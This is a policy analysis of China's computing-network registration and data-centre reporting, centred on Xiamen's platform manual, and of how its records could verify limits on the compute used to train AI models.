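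This market monitoring covers the same four areas as the regulator's system: resources, platforms, scheduling between providers, and applications. The same interfaces may well supply data to both, but the two systems have different purposes. The construction plan describes market monitoring as management of the "whole process" of the computing market. That could include individual orders, but it could equally mean daily totals of supply, sales and prices. The plan does not list the fields to be collected. If a node reports only that its providers sold 2 million card-hours in a month, the ministry cannot tell whether one customer bought half of them.

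In a project in Sichuan province, China Mobile connected its computing to the regional platform in stages, which CAICT calls "shallow" and "deep" access. With shallow access, machines get identifiers and a gateway tracks their total capacity and use. With deep access, the platform can also open and cancel a customer's resources. China Mobile connected more than 540 P of computing in the province and gave the platform deep access to its public cloud.

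The difference affects what information the platform can get about a training run. If a customer orders directly from China Mobile and the machines have only shallow access, the platform may detect that they are busy but doesn't need to identify who is using them. If the order goes through the platform, the platform handles at least the customer's account and the resources it opens. This second route gives the platform more information but was used less. By early 2026, just over ten customers had ordered online through the Sichuan section of China Mobile's marketplace.

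The government may also decide to limit what operators pass on. The action plan calls for market rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing, including privacy requirements. It also supports independent assessments of whether connections, trades and service quality are trustworthy. These assessments would protect buyers from sellers who deliver less than they promised, but an assessor who can check a seller's metering could also help a verifier.

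### Whether a private cluster must register

The interconnection rules do not require a company to register a cluster it keeps for its own use, though separate surveys may require it to report that the cluster exists.

The 2025 action plan uses the term "public computing resources" (公共算力资源) throughout but does not define it. The term can't mean only state property, because one of the plan's goals is to connect the public computing resources of China's leading computing companies. The ministry's explanation of the plan also refers to public resources with different owners. "Public" probably means offered to outside customers, which would include chips that a technology company rents out through its cloud but exclude a cluster it reserves for its own models.

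The ministry sent the plan to communications administrations, provincial industry departments and the big telecom companies, but not to private owners of clusters. It used verbs such as "encourage" and "promote" for most tasks and named no penalty for staying out of the network. The rules it wanted to write also include procedures for providers that leave.

The 2026 construction plan is more specific about what a participant must do, but it applies to companies that provide users with something, whether by supplying, reselling or scheduling computing, building applications on it, or connecting it with private lines. A laboratory that trains a model on its own chips does none of these things. If it does not register, it gets no identifier and cannot sell through the node, but this does not affect a laboratory that has nothing to sell.

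Even for sellers, the pressure to join is mostly commercial. In its 2026 call for partners, Shanghai asked computing suppliers to apply and to promise to connect to the platforms and report the type and scale of their resources. In return, the city offered to recommend them to customers and to give some of them policy or financial support. Cooperation would normally last at least a year. Suppliers that didn't apply would miss these benefits, but the call lists no other consequence.

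Shanghai has firmer tools. CAICT writes that the city uses "strong supervision" of operational security to bring computing centres into the system, and requires scheduling platforms to file their activity as a new line of business. Telecom licences could give the regulator further leverage over companies that sell computing, but probably less over a company that only uses its own machines. The central government has been gentler with the largest private owners. In June 2026, seven ministries said they would "guide" platform companies to link up their scattered computing resources, Yicai reported.

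The surveys also cover data centres outside the network. In *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), Shanghai's economy and informatization commission passed on the industry ministry's request that data centre companies enter every centre with more than 100 standard racks in China Computing Platform's registration system. The notice does not distinguish between public and private computing. At 2.5 kW a rack, 100 racks provide 250 kW, enough for about 200 AI chips if each needs roughly 1.25 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any single site capable of a very large training run, and even the sites with hundreds of chips that concerned Scher and Thiergart.

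A second survey followed in 2025, ordered by the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration. Shanghai's notice covered general and AI computing facilities that were planned, under construction or complete. The requested data included the number of chips and the proportion made in China. Companies were primarily responsible for the accuracy of their figures, and the commission said it would trace bad data and hold people to account. These terms are much closer to a reporting duty than anything in the interconnection plans.

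The survey still has two weaknesses as a register. First, it recorded the situation at midnight at the end of 31 March 2025, so a cluster planned and built later would not appear. Second, the notice addressed telecom operators, infrastructure companies and cloud companies, so a carmaker or an AI laboratory with a cluster in its own building might reasonably be unsure whether it had to reply.

The automated monitoring that the ministry ordered in January 2026 could solve the timing problem. It could also cover private clusters if the "key computing companies" include the large AI developers. The order concerns data on computing resources, however, which suggests that the ministry will collect data on capacity and perhaps use, but not necessarily on customers or jobs.

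Energy law gives the authorities another way to find large sites, whether or not the owners want to join a network. Under *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), Shanghai's inspectors check computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks against mandatory limits on energy use. Eight hundred such racks amount to about 2 MW, or some 1,600 chips on the same rough assumption. The city's inspection list, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*, includes several data centres of the private company GDS and an AI computing centre belonging to Tencent. An energy inspector has no reason to ask which models the chips are training, but could notice a large computing site missing from the ministry's register.

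## What data centres report about customers, workloads and chips

The industry ministry's plan for interconnection nodes names the areas that monitoring should cover, but not the figures a data centre must send. Xiamen, a port city in south-eastern China, has published a full list of such figures in the *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a 31-page manual for engineers who connect data centres to the city's scheduling platform. The manual gives the name and format of every field.

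A connected data centre sends the city a daily report on its hardware, customers and use, and files its contracts separately. An official with access to both could see which companies rent large amounts of AI computing and roughly how busy their chips are, but not what the chips are computing or whether one job occupies most of them.

### One day's report

The data centre first lists its pools of machines, the servers in each pool and every AI chip in each server. For each chip, or "computing card" (算力卡), it gives an ID, the brand, the model and the rated speed. The speed is in T, a thousandth of a P, and the manual's examples include Huawei cards of 280 T. This list is close to the chip register that Scher and Thiergart proposed, and is more detailed than the national compute identifiers, which do not cover individual chips.

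The data centre also reports each customer's name, its unified social credit code (the 18-character number that identifies a registered Chinese organisation) and one of 20 industry codes. The industry codes are very broad. An AI developer would probably fall under software and information services, or under scientific research, along with thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

The social credit code is much more useful. If a developer rents chips from five data centres on the platform, the city can use the code to add up the five amounts. Fang Lei of DataCanvas described customers who combine capacity from several providers. The code would help with these customers, but only where all the providers report to Xiamen. A corporate group may rent through subsidiaries that have their own codes, so officials would need to consult ownership records too.

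For each customer, the data centre then reports the computing capacity rented that day, in P, and how much of it comes from domestic chips and how much from Nvidia chips. There is no field for other foreign makers. This split probably reflects official interest in replacing American chips, but it would also help a verifier narrow down which machines a customer could be using.

The most detailed data are the hourly readings. For each customer, the data centre sends six percentages for every hour, or 144 a day, showing the use of GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip), ordinary processors, memory, storage, GPU memory and network bandwidth. A 90-day training run would produce 2,160 readings of GPU use, enough to follow its progress from week to week.

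In the manual's sample data, one customer's GPU use falls to 48% at five in the morning and peaks at 95% at ten. These invented figures illustrate what an official might learn. The pattern would suit a service that people use during the day, whereas Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant load.

Data centres upload their contracts through a separate interface. For each one, they enter the contract number, the customer, the price, the signing, start and end dates, a code for the intended application and a short description. The form has no field for the amount of computing, but the contract itself will often specify the number and type of chips.

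### The fields against the three tests

The table sets Xiamen's fields against the tests of completeness, resolution and authenticity.

| Data | Completeness | Resolution | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools, servers and storage | Public pools only | Each machine | Inspectors could count them |
| Cards: ID, server, brand, model, rated speed | Every card in those pools | Each card | Inspectors could count them |
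| Customers: name, credit code, industry | Organisations that rent | Each organisation | Officials could check the company register |
| Capacity rented, domestic and Nvidia | All rented capacity | One total per customer per day | Contracts and payments could confirm it |
| Capacity sold and left over, number of customers, site-wide usage rates | The whole site | One figure per site | Should agree with the other fields |
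| Six hourly percentages | Rented machines only | One set per customer per hour | No outside check |
| Contracts: dates, price, application, file | Rentals under contract | Each contract | Two parties signed it |

The reporting is weakest on completeness. Every message must carry a label for the type of pool, and the manual allows only the value "public", so a company that wanted to report a private cluster could not label it correctly.

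The hourly readings from connected data centres are also incomplete. They are organised by customer, so they omit cards that nobody has rented. These cards count towards the site's "remaining" capacity, and no field shows whether they are busy. An operator could therefore train its own model on unrented cards without the training appearing in its report, even if every figure were accurate.

Resale creates a similar problem. The customer in the report is the organisation that rents from the data centre. If a cloud company rents 500 P and resells it to 40 others, the report shows the city a single customer with 500 P. To find out who used the chips, officials would need the cloud company's records.

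Some of these figures can be checked against each other. The ratings of all the cards should add up to the capacity sold plus the capacity left over, and the amounts customers rent should add up to the capacity sold. The platform could run both checks automatically. The manual's own sample message would fail them. Its two cards add up to only 0.5 P, against 512.3 P listed as sold and 512.2 P as left over, and its two customers rent only 200 P between them. The sample also gives the GPU usage rate as 40%, although half of the listed capacity is sold. The sample's numbers are made up, so these mismatches mean little, but real errors of this kind would be just as easy to catch.

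Anyone falsifying a report would make the totals agree, so it matters whether anyone has a reason to falsify one. Xiamen's subsidies give companies a reason to exaggerate. The city government's *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) offers companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year on eligible AI computing up to half of that spending back, from a fund of up to 50 million yuan a year. A customer and a data centre might both gain from overstating a rental. Overstatement is the less dangerous error for a training-run limit, because it makes the customer's maximum possible computing look too high. But a limit would give anyone near it a reason to understate their computing, and Xiamen's records so far can't show how people would behave under one.

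### When "usage" means rented capacity

Two of the fields have misleading names. One is the site-wide "usage rate" (使用率), which appears under the heading "real-time status". The manual defines it as the share of capacity allocated to customers, so it measures allocation rather than use.

The other is each customer's "usage" (使用量), which the manual defines as the total capacity the customer rents. A customer who rents 50 P and runs nothing on it still has a usage of 50 P. The manual uses a third term, "utilisation rate" (利用率), for the hourly percentages, and only these seem to describe what the machines are doing.

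Confusing these terms could lead an analyst to seriously underestimate a customer's computing. Suppose a customer's usage is 50 P and the site's usage rate is 50%, and the analyst multiplies the two to allow for idle time. The result is 25 P, but the customer's chips may have been busy all day at their full 50 P. The 50% rate reflects the unrented half of the site, which has nothing to do with this customer. For checking a limit, an underestimate like this is worse than making no correction.

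The manual doesn't specify whether an hourly reading is an average over the hour or a snapshot, or how the data centre should combine readings from thousands of chips into one percentage. If a customer uses both Huawei and Nvidia chips, the data centre reports a single GPU figure for all of them. Two data centres could therefore follow the manual exactly yet still report different numbers for the same work.

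### Missing fields

The report has no job ID, so if a customer runs one large training job and 50 small ones in the same week, the hourly readings combine them. A reading of 80% from a customer with 1,000 cards could mean that all the cards were 80% busy on one job, or that 800 were fully busy on several jobs and 200 were idle. A verifier could still calculate the customer's maximum total computation, but a training-run limit applies to each model separately.

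The report also doesn't show which cards each customer uses, only which cards a site has and how much capacity each customer rents there. City officials could sometimes work out which cards a customer uses, for instance if one customer rents the whole site. More often they would know only the division between domestic and Nvidia chips. The specific cards matter because 1,000 cards with fast links between them are far more useful for training a large model than 1,000 scattered ones. The manual has no field for these links, only one for the percentage of network bandwidth in use.

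The report does not show whether a customer is training models or running them. The closest information is the application code in the contract filing. The 13 codes all cover civil uses: transport, manufacturing, medicine, government services, finance, education, culture and tourism, cities, commerce, supply chains, agriculture, the sea, and business parks. A hospital would use the code for medicine whether it was training a model to read scans or only running one. None of the codes fits a military laboratory or a company building a general-purpose chatbot. Either could explain its work in the description, but the manual sets no rules for what to write there.

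The report does not include a power reading, although power would be one of the best checks on the other figures. A data centre's own software produces its utilization figures, but the grid company keeps an independent record of the electricity it supplies. If a site reported low GPU use for a month while consuming close to its maximum electricity, the city would have reason to send an inspector. Officials could ask the grid company for the site's total, but that would not show how much power each customer used.

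Even the card list is less precise than it looks, because the manual doesn't specify which type of arithmetic a card's rating should refer to. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the same card may have one rating for 16-bit arithmetic and another, often twice as high, for 8-bit. If a card's rating is a range, the manual tells data centres to report the highest value. One of its samples rates a Huawei Atlas 300T Pro at 280 T and another rates the same model at 300 T. The city's data bureau, 厦门市数据管理局, did specify 16-bit arithmetic in a guide to the city's AI subsidies, which set a minimum size of 100 P for new or expanded computing centres.

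An operator that replaced its software might also give every card a new ID. In the manual's examples, the IDs are long strings of the kind a database generates, and the manual doesn't require the manufacturer's serial number. A verifier who wanted to follow a chip from the factory to the data centre, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would need that number as well.

Most of these omissions make sense for a city that wants to match customers with spare machines and doesn't need to know what the machines already in use are running.

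### What encryption and signing prove

Xiamen's data centres encrypt and sign their messages, which might suggest that the readings are trustworthy. The procedure has four steps:

1. The data centre's software puts the day's figures into a message.
2. It encrypts the message with SM4, a Chinese standard cipher, using a key that the data centre and the platform share.
3. It joins together the data centre's ID, the time, the encrypted message and a second shared key, and runs them all through SM3, a Chinese standard hash function. The result is a short code that would change completely if anyone altered any part of the input. The manual calls this code the signature.
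4. It sends everything to the platform over a secure web connection.

The platform has the same keys, so it can repeat the calculation in step 3. If its code matches the one it received, the message came from someone who knows the key, and nobody changed it on the way. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message. The time stamp and a recommended five-minute expiry time make it harder to resend an old message as new.

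None of this shows that the figures are true. In the sample program that comes with the manual, one function fills in all the readings, and the program then encrypts and signs them. A reading of 20% gets a valid signature whether the chips were 20% busy or 95% busy. The manual lists eight error codes that the platform can send back to data centres, for problems such as a missing field or a wrong signature, but none for an implausible figure.

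In Xiamen's system, the platform has the same secret key as the data centre, so it could produce a valid message itself. The city has no reason to worry about that, since it knows what it received. But a foreign verifier who was shown the messages later could not tell whether the data centre or the platform had written them. Digital signatures of the kind used for contracts don't have this problem, because only the signer has the secret key and anyone can check the signature with a public one.

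Proper digital signatures would solve this problem at little cost, and China already has a national standard for them, SM2. They would show who sent a figure, but confirming that the figure is correct would still require an inspection, an outside measurement such as the electricity supply, or a trusted device close to the chips, like those Baker and colleagues proposed.

### Standards elsewhere in China

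Most of the comparable documents are drafts or "group standards" (团体标准), which industry associations publish and companies adopt voluntarily. Even a group standard in force therefore does not bind a data centre as a regulation would. Xiamen's manual is more practical, as a numbered first version for data centres that connect to the platform, but it does not require data centres to connect or set any penalties.

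The Sichuan communications society's *四川省智算中心计算资源调度实施规范* (2025) came into force as a group standard on 31 October 2025. China Mobile's Sichuan company is listed first among the organisations that drafted it. The specification covers scheduling inside an AI data centre. Like Xiamen's, its monitoring list includes processor, memory, GPU and network use. It adds the number of queued jobs and separate readings for NPUs, which are chips designed specifically for AI. It also requires logs of how each task ran and how the scheduler behaved, in a form that auditors can trace. These logs provide the job records that Xiamen's report lacks, but they go to the data centre's own monitoring system, and the specification has no format for sending them to the government.

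A national group standard on pooling different kinds of chips, *信息技术 智算服务 异构算力虚拟化及池化系统要求* (2025), has been in force since 29 December 2025. It requires systems to keep task logs and records of which users had access to which resources. It recommends billing by task type but does not require it. Systems "may" also support a compliance report that connects to a regulator's platform, but this is optional.

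The pooling standard also matters for private clusters, because it is meant for organisations that develop models as well as for data centres. PetroChina, State Grid, several banks and the technology company Baidu helped draft it. Companies like these probably want job records for internal purposes such as dividing costs between departments. State Grid's information and communication company has also led work on a draft about managing AI computing across several centres, *电力人工智能算力资源管理与调度技术要求*, which includes requirements for scheduling tasks. A private cluster may have good internal records even if it is missing from a city's platform.

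The pooling standard requires systems to divide a card among several users and to move tasks between machines while they run. This makes it harder to connect customers with cards, because a useful record would have to list who had which part of which card, and when.

Beijing's draft local standard for new AI computing centres, *人工智能算力中心建设规范*, requires one set of monitoring and logs for training jobs and another for inference. These logs would provide the distinction that Xiamen's report leaves out, at least for customers who use the centre's own training and inference tools. A customer who rented bare machines and installed its own software would not necessarily leave such logs. The draft also recommends collecting serial numbers from the optical modules that connect network cables, so collecting them from AI chips, which cost far more, is probably practical too.

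The most ambitious list of reporting requirements is in *算力监控平台建设技术规范*, a draft dated 22 April 2026 from an e-commerce business federation in Guangxi. It requires GPU load and other core readings at least once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, compared with 24 in Xiamen. The list also includes each task's type, priority and duration, and the energy use of equipment and machine rooms. Monitoring platforms would keep real-time data for at least three months and historical data for a year, long enough to cover most training runs. They would also pass data automatically from data centres to regional and national monitoring.

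This draft is not evidence of what Chinese data centres do. It isn't in force, and the English title on its cover, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", is apparently left over from a medical document. Its preferred way to collect data from machines that belong to someone else is through the owner's existing interfaces or from network traffic, without installing software on them, so the platform would often depend on readings that the owner supplies. The draft also requires automatic correction of missing and abnormal values. An abnormal value may be exactly what a verifier is looking for, so the platform would need to keep the original readings too.

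| Document | Status | Job records | Separates training from inference | Power or energy | Format for reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen manual | Version 1.0, for connected centres | No | No | No | Yes, field by field |
| Sichuan specification | Voluntary, in force | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pooling standard | Voluntary, in force | Yes | Optional, through billing | No | No |
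| Beijing standard | Draft | Yes | Yes | In the compute identifier; sensing power levels is recommended | No |
| Guangxi specification | Draft | Yes | Possibly, through task type | Yes | General requirement only |

Xiamen is fairly typical in what it measures, since GPU, processor, memory and network use appear in nearly every list. It seems unusual in requiring data centres to send hourly readings to a city platform under each customer's name. Shanghai's 2026 call for partners specified only the type and scale of resources among the data that suppliers must report. Other Chinese cities with scheduling platforms may not receive the data that Xiamen's manual describes.

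Providers often have more detailed data than Xiamen requires. Tencent's guide to its GetMonitorData interface explains how to retrieve readings for individual rented machines, with periods of 60 and 300 seconds as examples. A single request can return up to 1,440 readings, enough for a full day at one a minute. 优云智算, a smaller company that rents out GPUs, offers GPU readings for each machine through *GetCompShareInstanceMonitor*. OpenI's *application api doc* lists separate components for jobs, datasets, models and orders in Peng Cheng Laboratory's code for China Computing Net. Software that accepts whole tasks has to keep track of each one. Much of the detail missing from Xiamen's report therefore probably already exists, and the city could ask for it without requiring new sensors.

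National standards may eventually determine what every platform collects. The national committee for data standards, TC609, has a technical document, TC609-6-2025-05, on managing and scheduling the network's resources. The Guangxi draft cites this document as one of its foundations. Xiamen's manual doesn't mention it and has no field for the national compute identifier, so someone would have to match the city's IDs to the national ones. Digital Policy Alert's *National data standardisation technical committee opened consultation on seven technical documents* records that the committee sought comments in June 2025 on a set of drafts whose subjects included resource management and scheduling, and monitoring interfaces. The work on interfaces seems more likely than the work on scheduling to produce a national list of fields.

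Formal national standards are at an earlier stage. SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* lists 12 projects that began in January 2026, including guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform. The letter Z in the guidelines' project number marks them as a guidance document, which has less force than an ordinary national standard, so local governments may keep some freedom to choose their own data fields even after the guidelines are published.

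## Estimating a training run's size from the reported data

Xiamen's daily report has no field for FLOP, so anyone checking a limit would have to calculate the total:

FLOP = rated speed × seconds × share of rated speed achieved

The first two terms come from the capacity a customer rents and the number of days. The third is harder to estimate because the platform receives no measurement of it.

Heim and colleagues call an estimate theoretical if it assumes this share and empirical if it relies on measurements from the chips. Xiamen's records contain enough data for a theoretical estimate and some of the data needed for an empirical one.

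### A tenant with 1,000 P

If a tenant rents 1,000 P for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), its chips can perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the hourly readings average 85%, the estimate falls slightly, to 6.6 × 10^24. This is still an upper limit, because an idle chip does no arithmetic, but it depends on the data centre having measured busy time correctly, so a cautious official would keep the higher figure.

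If the tenant spent all 90 days training one model at 40% model FLOP utilization, the run's true size is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the estimate from the hourly readings.

The gap arises because a chip can count as busy while it waits for data, a problem that *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) also describes. Large clusters lose more time passing data between chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this loss at about 10–15% with 64 GPUs and adds that a badly placed job on 512 GPUs can run two to three times slower. Two tenants with identical rentals and similar GPU readings could therefore train models of quite different sizes.

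The developer can easily calculate model FLOP utilization by multiplying the tokens processed each second by the FLOP needed per token, then dividing by the chips' rated speed. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the tenant in the example would process about 670,000 tokens a second, or 5.2 trillion in 90 days. The platform does not have the token count or the model size. A regulator could ask the tenant for both and check that the compute they imply is under the ceiling.

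### How much of the rated speed do developers achieve?

The 40% in the example is a reasonable guess, but published figures vary widely. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40%, and Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one calculation.

| Training run | Chips | Share of rated speed | The example tenant's total at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | Nvidia H100 | 56% | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
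| *EngGPT2* (2026), main phase | Nvidia A100 | 21% | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), including restarts | Nvidia B300 | 18% | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest for the same rental. All three teams used Nvidia chips, so their results are only a rough guide to training on Huawei hardware.

A single percentage may not fit every stage of training, even for one model. The EngGPT2 team averaged 21% in the main phase of training, 14% when it taught the model to handle longer texts, and 8% in a later phase on fewer chips. In post-training, the final stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, the share stayed well below 10%. If a limit covers all these stages, an official who applies 21% to all of them will overestimate the total.

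When checking a limit, overestimates are safer than underestimates. An official who assumed 20% of rated speed when the tenant achieved 56% would miss almost two-thirds of the computation. It therefore makes sense to use the full rated speed to decide whom to clear, and a figure such as 40% only to estimate how much computation a remaining suspect probably did.

Better hardware could eventually remove the need to assume a share. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could securely report how much computing a training run used. It treats protection against tampering as an unsolved problem, particularly when a state owns the chips.

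### Problems with rated speed

The first term in the formula is ambiguous because Xiamen's manual does not specify whether a card's rating is for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs up to 256 T in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as much in 8-bit, according to *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026). Two data centres with identical sets of chips could therefore report 1,000 P and 2,000 P.

This can cause errors in both directions. If the tenant's 1,000 P is an 8-bit rating and the tenant trains in 16-bit arithmetic, the real ceiling is 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the run achieves 40% of that speed, it uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the ceiling calculated from the report.

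The opposite case is worse for a verifier. If 1,000 P is a 16-bit rating and the tenant does much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips can perform up to twice as many operations as the rating implies. The true ceiling could then be as high as 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and an official who relied on the reported figure would wrongly rule out a breach of a 10^25 limit. An agreement would also have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

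The manual lists two Huawei cards at 280 T, the Atlas 300T Pro for training and the Atlas 300I Duo for inference, but the two figures may refer to different precisions. Manufacturers often advertise inference cards by their 8-bit speed. If 280 T is a 16-bit figure for the training card and an 8-bit figure for the inference card, the inference card would manage only about 140 T in 16-bit arithmetic. The manual's sample program lists the inference card at 200 T, which matches neither 280 T nor 140 T. Only Huawei's data sheets could show which precision each figure refers to.

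The platform could largely avoid this problem by ignoring the reported ratings. Data centres already report the model of every card, so the city could look up each one in a single table of manufacturers' 16-bit and 8-bit speeds.

Even a manufacturer's figure is not exact. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on software for training models on cheaper Nvidia cards, reports tests of several of these cards on large matrix multiplications. The L40S reached only about 270 T of its advertised 362 T, while a gaming card reached up to 108% of its rated speed. A ceiling based on rated speeds therefore needs a small margin for cards that run faster than rated.

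Specialists' estimates can shift for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues wrote that a 10^26 FLOP training run would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilization. At Nvidia's 16-bit rating of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26.

Xiamen's records are better than some in this respect. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a web page about one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 GPU-hours delivered in the year to date. The cluster's accounting records don't keep the GPU model each job used, so nobody could convert a user's hours into FLOP. The page also warns that the scheduler records only that it assigned a GPU to a job, not whether the GPU was busy.

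### Which limits could the records check?

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the hardware needed to reach a given limit. The thresholds enacted or proposed so far differ by up to a factor of 10,000. The revoked American executive order required reporting above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

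| Limit | Capacity for a 90-day run at 40% | Equivalent in Ascend 910B chips | Capacity that could reach the limit in 90 days only at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32 EFLOPS | 126,000 | 12.9 EFLOPS |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 EFLOPS | 12,600 | 1.3 EFLOPS |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 P | 1,260 | 129 P |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.2 P | 13 | 1.3 P |

The last column is the right one for clearing customers. A tenant who rents less than the amount shown there cannot have reached the limit in 90 days on those machines, apart from the uncertainties about ratings. The tenant with 1,000 P can be cleared for the 10^26 and 10^25 limits but not for 10^24, because a training run at 40% utilization would have reached three times that limit.

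The records don't separate one job from another, but no single run at the reporting data centres can be larger than the customer's total there, so a total below the limit shows that none of the customer's runs there exceeded it. A total above the limit is only a reason to ask questions, because several smaller runs could add up to it.

Hourly customer records would be most useful for a limit of 10^26. A tenant would come under suspicion only if it rented about three-quarters as much AI computing as Shenzhen's entire platform has. Very few companies could do so, and a regulator could investigate all of them. A limit of 10^25 still seems manageable. Tenants with about 5,000 Ascend 910B chips would then come under suspicion, and many of them would be running popular services, but there would probably be few enough for officials to question each one.

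At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the records become much less helpful. A tenant with 500 such chips would need investigating, and a computing centre of 100 P qualifies for support under Xiamen's subsidy rules, so one customer in a fairly ordinary data centre could exceed the limit. At 10^22 FLOP, the records would hardly narrow the search, because a single server with eight 910B chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. Enforcing a limit this low would require inspections or records of individual jobs.

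Scher and colleagues cite training compute estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped both, but a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed them.

### One run, several providers

These ceilings fail if a customer uses machines that don't appear in the same set of records. Suppose a company rents 1,000 P from each of five providers. Each provider calculates a 90-day ceiling of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a 10^25 limit, but the five rentals together could have performed 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

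Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a regulator could catch this. They take the term "structuring" from banking, where criminals divide a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. Their method requires providers to know their customers, measure large jobs and report them to a central body. It has four steps:

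1. Each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training.
2. The central body collects all such jobs for each customer and adds up those that ran one after another.
3. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data.
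4. If a combined total or speed is too high, it orders an inspection.

For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining individual jobs from 10^24 FLOP upwards to catch parts of larger runs. They also want to check speed, because a long, slow run could otherwise stay below the threshold in each reporting period. They assume that a developer would train for at most about 18 months. Running at full speed, a system needs 2.1 EFLOPS to reach 10^26 FLOP in 18 months and 12.9 EFLOPS to reach it in 90 days. The regulator would therefore need at least 18 months of records, but Guangxi's draft monitoring specification requires only a year of data.

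Whether this works depends on how well each provider can recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defence fails if tenants can make training look like other work. Seferis and Fist anticipated this objection. They argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the operations the training needs, so a large job will still exceed the threshold for total operations. They accept that this will lead to unnecessary inspections.

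Their reply seems right for a provider that flags every large job, but such a provider would also flag many innocent ones. By the theoretical method, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would flag anyone who kept about 500 Ascend 910B chips for 90 days, including companies that only run models. When Seferis and Fist wrote, they expected very few customers to need inspecting. China's enormous use of AI models in 2026 makes that less likely. A regulator with too many suspects would want to use classification to shorten the list, and the objection would then apply in full.

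Seferis and Fist also note that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model almost independently, because the jobs would exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. They considered this unproven at large scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), however, finds that training methods with less communication make splitting a training run more feasible, and that detecting this will be difficult unless providers share information.

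### Joining records by social credit code

Xiamen can calculate a customer's total computing use and maximum computing speed, but it lacks the data on links between machines and traffic between data centres that Seferis and Fist's method requires. It does have each customer's social credit code, so a regulator could add up everything rented under one code. This would be simpler than their method because the regulator would not have to decide which jobs belonged together.

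In the example with five providers, joining records by customer code would reveal the 3.9 × 10^25 ceiling immediately, as long as all five reported the code to the same place. A city platform can join only the records it receives, so if two of the five providers were in another province, Xiamen's platform would calculate 2.3 × 10^25. If four were, its total would not look unusual. Joining records across the country would require a national body that received customer codes, not just totals of capacity and sales.

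Affiliated companies are a harder problem because each subsidiary has its own code. A group may rent under several codes for innocent reasons, such as when different parts of a business sign their own contracts. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks, which investigate the "beneficial owner" of a high-risk customer, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls it. Chinese officials would need to trace owners and group their codes only for fairly large tenants.

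The total usage of all companies under one owner is still a valid upper bound on any run by one of them, but it may be too high to show that any of them stayed within the limit. It may combine companies with no common AI project, such as a bank, a carmaker and a game studio. Grouping by ownership can also miss joint projects, because two independent companies may train a model together under a contract. Their codes would show no connection, so the regulator would have to learn about the project from the contract, the network traffic or the people involved.

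### What a fixed limit means over time

A FLOP limit restricts what models can do only indirectly, because developers can get the same capability from less computing as they improve their algorithms and data. Seferis and Fist use an estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests of AI models and estimated a factor of about six.

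At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^25 in a little over two years. At the faster rate, this would take about 15 months. A limit that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that need 10^27 FLOP today.

Figures from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggest that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is already too high to restrict much frontier work. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*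 (2026).

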